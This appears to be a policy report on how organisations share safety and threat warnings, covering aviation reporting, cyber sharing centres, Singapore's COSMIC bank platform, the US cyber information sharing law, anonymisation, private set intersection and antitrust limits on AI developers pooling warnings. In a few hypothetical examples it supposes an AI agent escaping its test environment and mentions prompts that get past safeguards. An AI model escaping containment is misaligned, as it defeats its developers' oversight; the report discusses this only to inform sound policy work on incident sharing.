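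Under EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff must report listed events within 72 hours. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. National authorities copy the reports into a central repository, which other countries' authorities can search.

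An authority has up to 30 days to copy a report to the repository after entering it in its own database, so a routine report may take more than a month to reach other countries. If the authority sees a matter that may concern other countries or require action, it must send the information on as soon as possible. Companies get much less information than authorities do, and an airline has to request data from the repository and can normally obtain only details about its own equipment, operations or field of activity. An airline may therefore not know what to ask for, even though reporting is compulsory. The EU's aviation safety agency partly fills this gap by publishing safety bulletins and issuing binding orders to inspect or repair aircraft.

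### What aviation's safety record can prove

Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airliner had a crash that killed more than one person. Supporters of ASRS and ASIAS often credit shared safety data, and the record is consistent with that, but other things changed too. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Airlines later added collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and more reliable engines. Accident rates also fell in countries that introduced confidential reporting years after the United States.

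Fatal crashes are now too rare to show the effect of one reporting system. Suppose a country averages twenty in ten years, and a new system prevents a fifth of them, lowering the average to sixteen. Without the system, the country would still have sixteen or fewer in 22% of ten-year periods by chance, so a decade of data could not establish that the system had worked.

Researchers could learn more from common precursors, such as aircraft that approach a runway too fast. Flight recorders capture these whether or not anyone reports them. If airlines joined a programme at different times, researchers could compare early and late joiners, much as Buchmueller and Carey compared states. Until such a study is done, the best evidence is individual cases in which a report led to an alert and then a repair. These cases show that the process can remove a hazard, but not how many deaths it has prevented.

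### Sector centres for cyber threats

In 1998 the US government asked industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and the financial industry opened one the following year. Hospitals, power companies and others now have their own. A member that sees an attack sends the details through a secure website or an automated connection, often without revealing its name to other members. The centre's analysts compare the report with others, remove information that could identify the victim and alert members. Each message carries a colour label showing who the recipient may share it with.

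Most centres rely on voluntary reports, but American electricity companies must report to theirs. Reliability rules require them to notify the electricity centre and the federal government within an hour of determining that a serious cyber incident has occurred. The companies reported no such incidents for 2015 or 2016. The energy regulator suspected that the threshold was too high, and in 2018 it ordered that the duty be extended to attempted break-ins. Companies must report these by the end of the next day.

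The centre for state and local governments began charging for membership after its federal funding ended in September 2025, so small towns with little security of their own could lose access to its warnings. The centres usually publish counts of members and alerts, but there is no good estimate of how much harm the centres prevent, because an alert that stops an attack leaves little trace.

The US government has planned a similar centre for AI. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second in importance among ways to improve AI security, but sixth in cost-effectiveness.

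### Banks that warn each other through COSMIC

Criminals can open accounts at several banks so that each bank sees only part of a scheme. In April 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched a platform called COSMIC to counter this. Six large banks use it to exchange information about suspicious customers. It covers the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the funding of weapons of mass destruction.

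A customer must show several warning signs before a bank may share anything. The thresholds then rise through three types of message, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore passes MAS bill on COSMIC*. Allen & Gledhill (2021), a law firm, set out how MAS meant them to work:

- *Request*: a bank asks another bank linked to the activity for information that could confirm or remove its suspicion.
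- *Provide*: when the signs are stronger, a bank sends a warning without waiting for a question. The recipient must reassess its own customer.
- *Alert*: a bank that has reported a customer to the authorities and decided to close the account adds the customer to a shared watchlist. The other banks check it when they assess existing or new customers.

The platform also automatically sends MAS information about any large network of suspicious customers that spans several banks. COSMIC therefore combines horizontal and vertical sharing, and it requires recipients to do something with a warning. However, the 2021 proposal set only a "reasonable" time for each step, not a fixed deadline.

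Sharing on COSMIC has not become mandatory. MAS planned from the beginning to make part of it mandatory after a voluntary first phase, and still planned to do so when Parliament passed the law in 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*. In May 2026, Sun (2026) still described sharing as voluntary in *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. That August, MAS announced that it would add other major banks and further risks within two years, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). The announced expansion allows more sharing but does not make it mandatory.

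FATF, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, reports results from COSMIC's first year in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). The banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, covering more than 1.6 billion Singapore dollars (about US$1.2 billion), and closed 1,152 accounts. The sharing directly exposed two suspicious networks, and further checks exposed several more.

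These figures show that the banks acted on what they received, but not that money laundering fell. Criminals may have moved to banks outside the platform, and some of the closed accounts may have belonged to honest customers. Singapore's banks were also getting better at detection for other reasons. Under a separate programme to strengthen controls at the largest domestic banks and at digital banks, reports that followed the use of data analytics rose from 270 in the second quarter of 2022 to 2,694 in the second quarter of 2024.

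If one bank wrongly puts a customer on a shared watchlist, that customer may struggle to keep an account at any bank that uses the list. The 2021 proposal would require a bank to let customers explain themselves before it closes their accounts. MAS has said it will weigh wider sharing against the risk that banks drop customers unnecessarily, according to Fintech News Singapore.

### One central body or direct exchange

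Organisations could also warn each other directly, but each would then need a link to every other organisation instead of one link to a central body. For n organisations, that means n(n − 1)/2 links instead of n, so ten organisations would need 45 links and sixty would need 1,770. Every link takes work, because the two sides have to agree on a secure channel, a format and rules for handling secrets. An organisation joining a direct network of sixty would have to make sixty such arrangements, compared with one if it joined a central body.

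Direct exchange also requires more trust. Each of sixty organisations would have to trust the other 59 with its warnings, whereas with a clearing house that removes identities, each would have to trust only the clearing house. Banks using COSMIC still have to trust one another, because they see each other's information about named customers. MAS (2024) told Parliament that one reason to start with only six banks was that they needed to build confidence in each other. The number of pairs that must trust each other would rise from 15 with six banks to 435 with thirty.

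If a central body goes offline, loses its funding or overlooks a report, the failure affects every member, whereas a broken direct link affects only two organisations. An intruder who gets into a central database may also find every member's confidential data. The body can reduce these risks by keeping a backup system and deleting details it no longer needs, but deletion makes it harder to match later reports with old ones.

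A sender who knows whom to warn can do it faster directly than through a clearing house. ASRS may take three days to read a report, and a clearing house with that delay would be too slow against a fast-spreading attack. But some senders, like the AI developer in the waterworks example, do not know who is at risk. A central body with a list of users could pass their warnings on.

Another arrangement leaves most records where they are. In Singapore, task forces of banks and officials pass case details to selected institutions, which search their own files and report what they find. In 2019 one bank told the police about a company that seemed to be inventing shipments. The police shared information with other banks, which then filed reports too. The company's former finance chief later received a 20-year sentence for cheating 16 financial institutions out of more than US$469 million. According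 to FATF, both banks and authorities thought this partnership produced real results.

This arrangement exposes fewer secrets than a central database, but it depends on somebody already having a suspicion, as FinCEN's requests to American banks do. Lawmakers could require organisations to send urgent warnings directly to anyone they know is at risk, with a copy to the clearing house. The clearing house could then look for other people in danger and include the event in its counts.

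## Protecting trade secrets and those who report

An organisation that reports a warning gives others information they could use against it. If an AI developer reports a break-in, the report may reveal how its systems work or include messages that customers expected to stay private. Customers may sue, a regulator may open a case, and a journalist may obtain the report. If the developer has not yet fixed the flaw that let the intruder in, a leaked report could also help another intruder.

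Lawmakers have a protection for each of these risks, but each makes reports less useful or reduces public accountability.

| Risk to the reporter | Usual protection | What the protection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn trade secrets | Exemption from public records requests; limits on passing the report on | Outside researchers cannot check the findings |
| Customers lose their privacy | Removal of personal data | Analysts find it harder to match reports about the same person |
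| Lawsuits | A shield against claims over the sharing; preserved legal privilege | People harmed by a careless report may have no remedy |
| Punishment by the regulator | A *use limit*, a rule on what the recipient may do with the information | A regulator may learn of a breach that it cannot punish |
| Bad publicity | Removal of the reporter's name | Customers cannot tell which companies to avoid |
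| Attackers learn of an unfixed flaw | A small circle of readers until the repair is ready | Other users of the product do not know they are in danger |

### The American law on cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 combines most of these protections. Before Congress passed it, company lawyers often advised against sharing. Daniel (2025), in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*, recalls that fear of lawsuits and antitrust claims discouraged companies even where the legal risk may not have been real. The Act is an information gateway. It does not require companies to share warnings, nor does it require a company that receives one to act on it or warn anyone else (U.S. Code, 2015).

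The Act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information that describes an attack, such as the address of a malicious website or a method of getting past a security control. A defensive measure is a way to detect or stop an attack, such as a filter that blocks the website. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows companies to share both kinds of information with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it.

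These definitions save companies from negotiating what each agreement covers. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which Daniel leads, uses them for an exchange among about 35 cybersecurity companies. Members must supply a set amount of information every week, which limits free riding.

The definitions also leave gaps. In the waterworks example, the AI developer could report the internet addresses that the suspicious user connected from. But the Act would probably not cover a warning about a user who described a plan to stab someone, because the plan threatens no computer system. CRS notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, or explicitly cover devices such as home routers, which attackers have targeted.

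Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information it knows to be personal and that is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. The developer would have to delete the user's questions about a medical problem but could keep the questions about breaking into the control unit.

This rule seems to have worked. Officials at all seven agencies that IC OIG reviewed said they had shared no unrelated personal information in 2023 and 2024 and had received no notices of a failure to remove it. These are the agencies' own statements, but Daniel also knew of no major privacy problem that outside groups had made public. Defenders rarely need to know who a customer is to block an attack.

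Recipients need context, and technical facts alone provide little. Commerce Department officials told the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community that many indicators from the government's automated feed contained too little information to show whether they were still relevant.

If someone sues a company for sharing or receiving information in line with the Act, the court must promptly dismiss the case. For information sent to the federal government, this protection generally applies only if the company used the Department of Homeland Security's channel, with exceptions such as talks with the company's own regulator. According to Daniel, the FBI wanted companies to have the same protection when they reported directly to it, but Congress would not agree so soon after Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American surveillance. The department must instead pass the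 information to the other agencies without unnecessary delay.

The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information, but not over the event behind it. Customers whose data was stolen can still sue the company for poor security. But if a company wrongly reports a small shop's website as malicious, the shop cannot sue over the report as long as the company followed the Act.

Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies must withhold the shared information from public records requests and have no discretion to release it. Sharing also does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, the right to keep certain material, such as advice from a lawyer, out of court. Without that rule, an opponent in a lawsuit could argue that the company gave up its privilege by showing the material to an agency. The Act does not, however, block disclosure that another law requires in a criminal prosecution.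 It also contains an antitrust exemption, which some people see as a model for other industries.

### Use limits and their exceptions

Federal agencies may use information shared under the Act for cybersecurity and to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, or to a serious threat to a child. Prosecutors may use it for crimes arising from those threats of death, injury or economic harm, and for some listed offences, including identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Federal, state and local authorities may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them.

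The use limit covers only lawful activity, so it may not protect a hospital if an indicator reveals that the hospital broke a security rule. Agencies may also draw on shared information when they write new cybersecurity rules, so a company's report could lead to stricter regulation of its whole industry. American nuclear companies worried about the same thing before Three Mile Island.

A use limit is also hard to enforce. Suppose a regulator reads a company's report on Monday and demands its security logs on Tuesday. The company may suspect that the report prompted the demand, but the regulator can say it had already planned an inspection.

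Most limits on how reports can be used have exceptions for serious wrongdoing, because otherwise people could escape punishment by reporting their own offences. The FAA, for example, waives penalties for many pilots who report a mistake to NASA's system within ten days. It does not waive them if the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident, or if the FAA has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. These exceptions make the protection less certain. A pilot who took a shortcut may decide not to report it if they don't know whether the FAA would call it deliberate.

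Prosecutors have made little visible use of the American Act's exceptions. Senior prosecutors told IC OIG that they could not recall a case that used information shared under the Act as evidence, though the Justice Department does not count such cases. The department also said that, after ten years of legal protection, some companies still expected cooperation with law enforcement to cause trouble with regulators or harm their business.

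### What happened when the Act lapsed

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it did so on 30 September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. The law that ended the shutdown revived the Act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. That extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so it also covered companies that had shared information while the Act was not in force. In September Congress passed another extension, to 11 December 2026.

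Congress has not agreed on a longer renewal. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate had not started debating its version when MeriTalk reported on it in November. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held up long extensions because he wants to address concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

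The government's funding also runs out on 11 December. Lawmakers returned to Washington on 30 November without an agreed plan to extend it (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). The White House has asked for a temporary funding bill lasting until 31 March, and the defence bill was unfinished in late November, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Either bill could extend the Act, but a third lapse was still possible at the start of December.

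Companies could legally continue sharing during the lapses, but without the Act's protections (Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025)). About a month into the first lapse, a senior official at CISA, the cybersecurity agency, said that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025)). The official was calling for a ten-year renewal, so had little reason to play down the damage.

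Others noticed a slowdown in sharing. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the security think tank CNAS, reports that the security chief of the health industry's sharing centre found companies less willing to send information to the government, while federal agencies seemed to be sending less back. The head of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said that lawyers were "slowly being reinserted" into decisions about sharing, according to Inside Cybersecurity. Before 2015, legal reviews often took so long that the information was out of date when it arrived.

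These accounts contain no figures, and most come from people who wanted the Act renewed. The shutdown may also explain why the health centre heard less from federal agencies. Senators had proposed retroactive protection within weeks of the expiry, so companies had some reason to expect it. The six-week lapse is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the Act expired for good.

Legal protection has not guaranteed sharing either. The government's automated feed shrank sharply between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was fully in force. Most of the fall came from one federal body, which had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record.

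Repeated short extensions could do more harm to new schemes than to old ones, whose members already know and trust each other. In 2026 the Treasury set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws. Industry associations told Congress that the administration had said the scheme depends on the Act's protections.

### Marking who may read a message

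Companies that receive information under the Act must obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on it. Cybersecurity staff usually express these restrictions with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The current version dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may read the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
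| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients if they need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, such as its industry, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The Treasury uses the labels to decide who should receive an indicator. Visner (2026) told Congress that the space industry's sharing centre also uses them to control who gets its reports. Organisations do not always keep up with changes to the protocol. A bulletin from Health-ISAC (2025), the health industry's centre, still carried the label "white", which FIRST had renamed "clear" three years earlier.

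The label does not technically prevent recipients from sharing the message, so the sender has to trust them to respect the label. Where no law or contract makes it binding, the main penalty for ignoring it is that people stop sending messages to the offender.

A label that is too strict can keep a warning from someone who needs it. Suppose the cybersecurity agency marks its message about the flawed control unit "amber+strict". The water company's engineer may read it but not show it to the outside contractor who maintains the pumps. The agency could avoid this by writing two versions, a red one that explains how it learned of the flaw and a green one that contains only the steps for protecting the unit.

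People also apply restrictions by habit. The IC OIG's review is unclassified and anyone can read it online, but its second page still forbids recipients from passing it on without permission.

### Why removing a name may not hide the reporter

A clearing house can remove the reporter's name, but this works well only if many others could have written the report. Suppose each yes-or-no detail, such as whether the event happened at night, fits half of the remaining candidates. Identifying one pilot among 100,000 would then take about 17 details. Identifying one company among five would take only three details, and a single rarer detail could be enough.

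Details in a published account can identify a developer even if it isn't named. Suppose five frontier developers report to a clearing house, which publishes an account of an AI agent that escaped its test environment. The clearing house mentions that the developer runs its models on its own computers, which is true of two of the five, and that the escape happened a week before a product launch. Only one of those two launched anything that month, so anyone who follows the industry can identify the developer. The other four developers can do so even more easily, since each can rule itself out.

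Totals can also reveal an individual organisation's figures. If a clearing house announces that two developers had seven break-ins between them, the one that had three knows that the other had four. Statistical offices often refuse to publish a figure with fewer than three contributors for this reason. Even that rule fails if all but one of the contributors publish their own numbers.

The clearing house could hide the reporter in a larger group by publishing developers' reports together with those from cloud hosts and deployers. It could also wait and publish a year's reports at once, but that would be too late for an urgent warning. Leaving out more details would protect the reporter but, as with aviation alerts, could make the account too vague to use. In an industry of five companies, lawmakers would do better to assume that rivals will identify the reporter, and to protect it by limiting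 how its report can be used.

### Finding shared records without showing the rest

Sometimes two organisations need to know only which records they have in common. For example, two AI developers may each have a list of accounts they closed for suspected hacking. They want to know whether the same people used both services, but neither wants to reveal its whole list, which may include innocent customers. *Private set intersection* is a family of methods that let them find the shared entries without revealing the rest.

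In one common method, the developers first use the same public rule to turn each account's email address into a number. Each then chooses a secret power. In this example, developer A chooses 3 and developer B chooses 5. They follow these steps:

1. Each developer raises its numbers to its own secret power, divides each result by 47 and keeps only the remainder. It sends the remainders to the other developer.
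2. The other developer does the same to the numbers it has received, using its own secret power, and sends back the results in the same order.
3. Both developers compare the two final lists.

| Developer | Account's number | After its own secret power | After the other's secret power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| A | 7 | 14 | **3** |
| A | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| B | 7 | 28 | **3** |
| B | 11 | 29 | 43 |
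| B | 13 | 40 | 33 |

For account 7, developer A calculates 7³ = 343, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 47. After the first step, the account appears as 14 on A's list and 28 on B's. After the second step, it appears as 3 on both, because (7³)⁵ and (7⁵)³ are both 7¹⁵. The developers now know that they share account 7. Developer A has seen only disguised numbers for B's other two accounts.

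With numbers this small, developer A could try every possible power until it found B's secret. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the secret with ordinary computers. The method is already in everyday use. In 2019, for example, Google released a tool that uses a version of it to warn people if their passwords have leaked.

Private set intersection finds only what both sides record in the same form. If one developer writes an address in capitals and the other in small letters, the two versions produce unrelated numbers unless both developers agree to convert everything to small letters first. If one lists email addresses and the other lists payment cards, they will find no match even if they have the same customers. The method would probably have failed in the waterworks example too, because the three organisations held different kinds of record. The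 developer and the water company could have found a match only if both had logged internet addresses and the intruder had used the same one each time.

The basic method also depends on both sides submitting honest lists. A developer could add the names of people it was curious about and learn from any match that its rival had closed their accounts. The two sides can make this harder by limiting the lists' length and letting an auditor check them. Each side also learns how long the other's list is, unless both add dummy entries. A match shows that both developers closed the account but not why, so they still need legal permission to discuss it.

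### Should reports be confidential or public?

Supporters of confidentiality argue that organisations will say less if the public can read their reports. They can cite a case from March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security abolished a council in which companies and agencies could discuss weaknesses without having to open their meetings or records to the public. Oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government findings that a cybersecurity working group had already produced, and cancelled a meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share. Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), which describes the episode, argues for restoring the protections. One industry's reaction cannot show how common such refusals are.

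Those who want reports published reply that secrecy protects careless companies along with honest ones. Customers cannot avoid a company with repeated break-ins if they never hear about the break-ins, and victims may not learn why they were harmed. Published reports may also help outsiders press an agency to act on a danger it has neglected. If the public had seen a count of close encounters near Reagan National airport before the 2025 collision, the FAA would have found it harder to leave the helicopter route where it was.

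Secrecy is easiest to justify for voluntary reports, because a company that dislikes publicity can stop sending them. Although companies with a legal duty to report don't have that choice, Congress still exempted compulsory reports under its 2022 cyber incident law from public records requests and preserved legal privilege for them, according to the U.S. Code. The remaining argument for secrecy is that companies are more candid in compulsory reports if those reports stay confidential. That is plausible for an engineer's opinion about what went wrong, but less so for facts an inspector could check, such as the date of a break-in.

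The usual compromise is to keep the reports confidential and publish a summary. IC OIG's review of the 2015 Act is such a summary, and it includes some useful facts about the government's performance. For example, it reports that a Treasury security team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. But it doesn't identify any company that shared poor information or show whether a particular warning stopped an attack.

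Summaries can therefore help the public judge a clearing house, but not the organisations that report to it. The summaries may also leave out the most important fact, as the nuclear regulator's account of Davis-Besse did. An independent inspector with access to the full reports and enough technical knowledge could spot such omissions.

Lawmakers could also vary the disclosure rules with the severity of the event. They could require a clearing house to name the company after an incident that caused serious harm, since the victims have a strong claim to know, but to leave names out of the near-miss reports it publishes. For unfixed flaws, they could follow security researchers, who often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. The deadline gives the maker time to protect its customers and a reason not to delay.

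## Competition law when rivals share warnings

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, applies when rival AI developers privately warn each other about an intruder. It limits what rivals may tell each other, because they could use such conversations to keep prices high or hold back better products. *Competitively sensitive information* is the legal term for prices, output, release plans and other facts that would help rivals coordinate. Most technical warnings contain none. An agreement to slow down development carries much more legal risk than sharing warnings, but participants in the American debate of 2026 often treated the two as one question.

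### How information helps rivals to collude

Suppose two companies secretly agree to keep their prices high, and each earns $30 million a month. If one of them cuts its price, it earns $50 million a month until the other notices and does the same. Both then earn $20 million a month. A company that keeps to the agreement earns $360 million in a year. One that breaks it on the first day earns $270 million if its rival notices after a month, but $510 million if its rival takes nine months. Over the year, breaking the agreement is more profitable if the rival takes more than four months to notice.

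If two companies that have agreed to keep prices high exchange sales figures every week, neither can cheat for long without the other noticing, so the agreement holds and customers keep paying too much. Figures from two years ago would be little help in detecting cheating. Similarly, AI developers that agree to hold back better models would each want to see the other's training plans to check that the other was complying. A list of malicious internet addresses would not help them do this.

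### American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A developer that decides by itself to delay a model has made no agreement, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts judge agreements between rivals in two ways. Some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without asking what effect they had. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

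Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case about makers of gypsum board, the Supreme Court said that even an exchange of prices is not always illegal, and that its legality depends largely on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Courts are more suspicious if the industry has few companies, or if the information is recent, secret and specific to one company. Frontier AI has few companies, so developers have to rely on the information they share being harmless to competition. A plaintiff can also use an exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices.

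A good motive does not make an agreement that suppresses competition lawful. In another 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it could forbid its members to compete on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. A warning that helps a rival repair a dangerous flaw is easier to defend, because competition is supposed to produce better products.

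Felstead thinks most sharing of incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty may still deter companies. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce antitrust law, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. A developer's lawyers therefore cannot rely on leniency from a single agency.

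### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and *concerted practices* that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement. If a company receives a rival's plans and stays in the market, the authorities presume that it has taken those plans into account. The EU's highest court held in 2009, in a case about Dutch mobile phone companies, that a single meeting can be enough for this presumption to apply.

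The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how EU competition law applies to information exchange. If rivals exchange their future prices, for example, the Commission can treat the exchange as a restriction "by object" and does not have to prove that it had any effect. For less sensitive information, the Commission assesses the likely effects, using factors such as how concentrated the market is and how old, detailed and public the information is. Companies can defend a restrictive exchange if it brings real benefits, consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains.

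The guidelines recommend precautions such as having an independent third party handle sensitive data. A company that receives information it should not have can protect itself by objecting clearly or telling the authorities. For example, if one developer's warning mentions next month's launch, the recipient should say in writing that it doesn't want such details.

### How far a legal duty protects companies

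A sharing duty removes most of the competition law risk if each company reports only to a public authority, because the companies have agreed nothing with one another. The risk returns if the authority sends one company's plans to the others.

A law could instead order rivals to share warnings with each other, or to stop work after a dangerous discovery. Felstead concludes that developers that pause because the law requires it do not break American antitrust law. But the protection covers only what the law requires. If two developers meet to exchange a compulsory incident report and then discuss prices, the duty to report does not protect the price discussion.

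Similarly, EU courts hold that Article 101 does not apply to companies if legislation leaves them no choice, but does apply if it merely encourages them to cooperate. In the United States, a state law that authorises rivals to restrict competition protects them only if the state has clearly adopted that policy and actively supervises what they do. An American law also gives no protection in Europe, where the same developers sell their models.

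A law that requires rivals to share warnings can also specify what they must not share. REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, requires companies that register the same substance to share certain safety data, partly to avoid repeating tests on animals. It also bars them from exchanging information about their market behaviour, such as production capacity, sales volumes or market shares. A sharing duty for AI could similarly bar companies from exchanging launch dates, prices and the size of planned training runs.

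### Three kinds of message

| Kind of message | Examples | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical warnings | An intruder's internet addresses; a prompt that gets past safeguards; the flaw an AI agent used to leave its test environment | Low | Rivals can use them to fix flaws, but hardly to coordinate prices or output |
| Test results and capability findings | An unreleased model's score at finding software flaws; a dangerous ability that appeared during training | Uncertain | A result may warn of a hazard and also reveal how far the developer has got |
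| Release dates and development pace | Launch plans; the size of the next training run; an agreed pause | High | Rivals could stop hurrying, and courts may treat an agreed delay as a restriction of output |

One message can contain all three. Suppose a developer writes that an agent running its next model, due in June, scored 80% on a hacking test and then used a certain flaw to escape. Other developers need to know about the flaw at once, but they don't need the release date. It is harder to say whether they need the score. From it they could learn that models of that strength may attempt an escape, but also that a stronger competitor is coming.

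Developers can make test results safer to share by reporting only that a model crossed a danger threshold, or by waiting until the model is public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already public. Felstead considers this a shortcoming because testing unreleased models would allow earlier warnings. However, access to an unreleased model might let a rival work out the developer's undisclosed commercial plans. Developers can reduce this risk by having security staff handle the exchange and keep the results from colleagues who set prices and launch dates.

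For an agreed pause, small differences in design matter a great deal. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme, proposed by Alaga and Schuett in 2023, in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- *Voluntary pausing*: each developer decides for itself. Without an agreement there is little legal risk.
- *A pausing agreement*: developers promise one another that all will pause if one model fails. A court might well treat this as an output restriction and condemn it per se.
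- *A shared auditor*: each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when told that any developer's model has failed. This still links one company's output to another's results, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
- *A legal requirement*: the law orders the pause, so complying with it is lawful.

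According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to pay for joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable. It may therefore be lawful to share the warning that leads to a pause, even if agreeing to pause is unlawful.

### What the American agencies have said

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, mainly because such information is technical and very different from prices, costs or output plans. The statement built on a letter from 2000, in which the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge an electricity research institute's plan to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Congress added an antitrust exemption for cyber threat information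 in the 2015 Act.

A legal briefing on Mondaq finds the 2014 statement a useful model for warnings about flaws in AI models, misuse and incidents. It does not settle whether developers may discuss capabilities, release timing or the pace of development.

The agencies also had broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, dating from 2000. These explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason and set out "safety zones" for projects they would normally leave alone. One zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could replace it. In an industry of five developers, a project with more than two members would leave fewer than three developers outside it, so the zones would have been little use for an industry-wide warning scheme.

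In December 2024 the agencies withdrew these guidelines without replacing them. Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. Felstead saw the change of leadership as a chance for new guidelines that would cover AI safety. In 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines. The withdrawal did not affect the 2014 statement, so developers have more guidance on sharing attack data than test results.

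### The waiver dispute of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on frontier developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight report that Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wrote that they would need government support, possibly through mediation or antitrust waivers. PYMNTS describes the request as a narrow waiver for safety work. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

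OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed that the companies needed a waiver. He said on 15 September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to cooperation among airlines. The comparison works for warnings, which airlines have pooled for decades, but it does not extend to agreements to limit output, because airlines are not allowed to agree to fly less.

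Officials were sceptical too. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who then ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work, pointed to the 2014 statement and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. According to Mondaq, two enforcers from the previous administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also opposed special treatment. Kanter argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

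On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, lists the case among the quarter's new lawsuits. The plaintiffs must show an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. They may also point to Lehane's remark about weeks of discussions, though talking about safety does not amount to agreeing to slow down. Whatever its merits, the case shows why developers worry about private plaintiffs, whom neither Ferguson nor Woodward can stop from suing.

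The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether developers that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. The most common answer in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, was that they need no exemption but that guidance would help. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition. At least one was open to an exemption. The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating releases, so their opposition is weaker evidence against an exemption limited to warnings.

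### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, before Amodei's essay. It would exempt organisations from antitrust law when they exchange information or help each other to deal with a listed AI security risk, and when they agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce such a risk.

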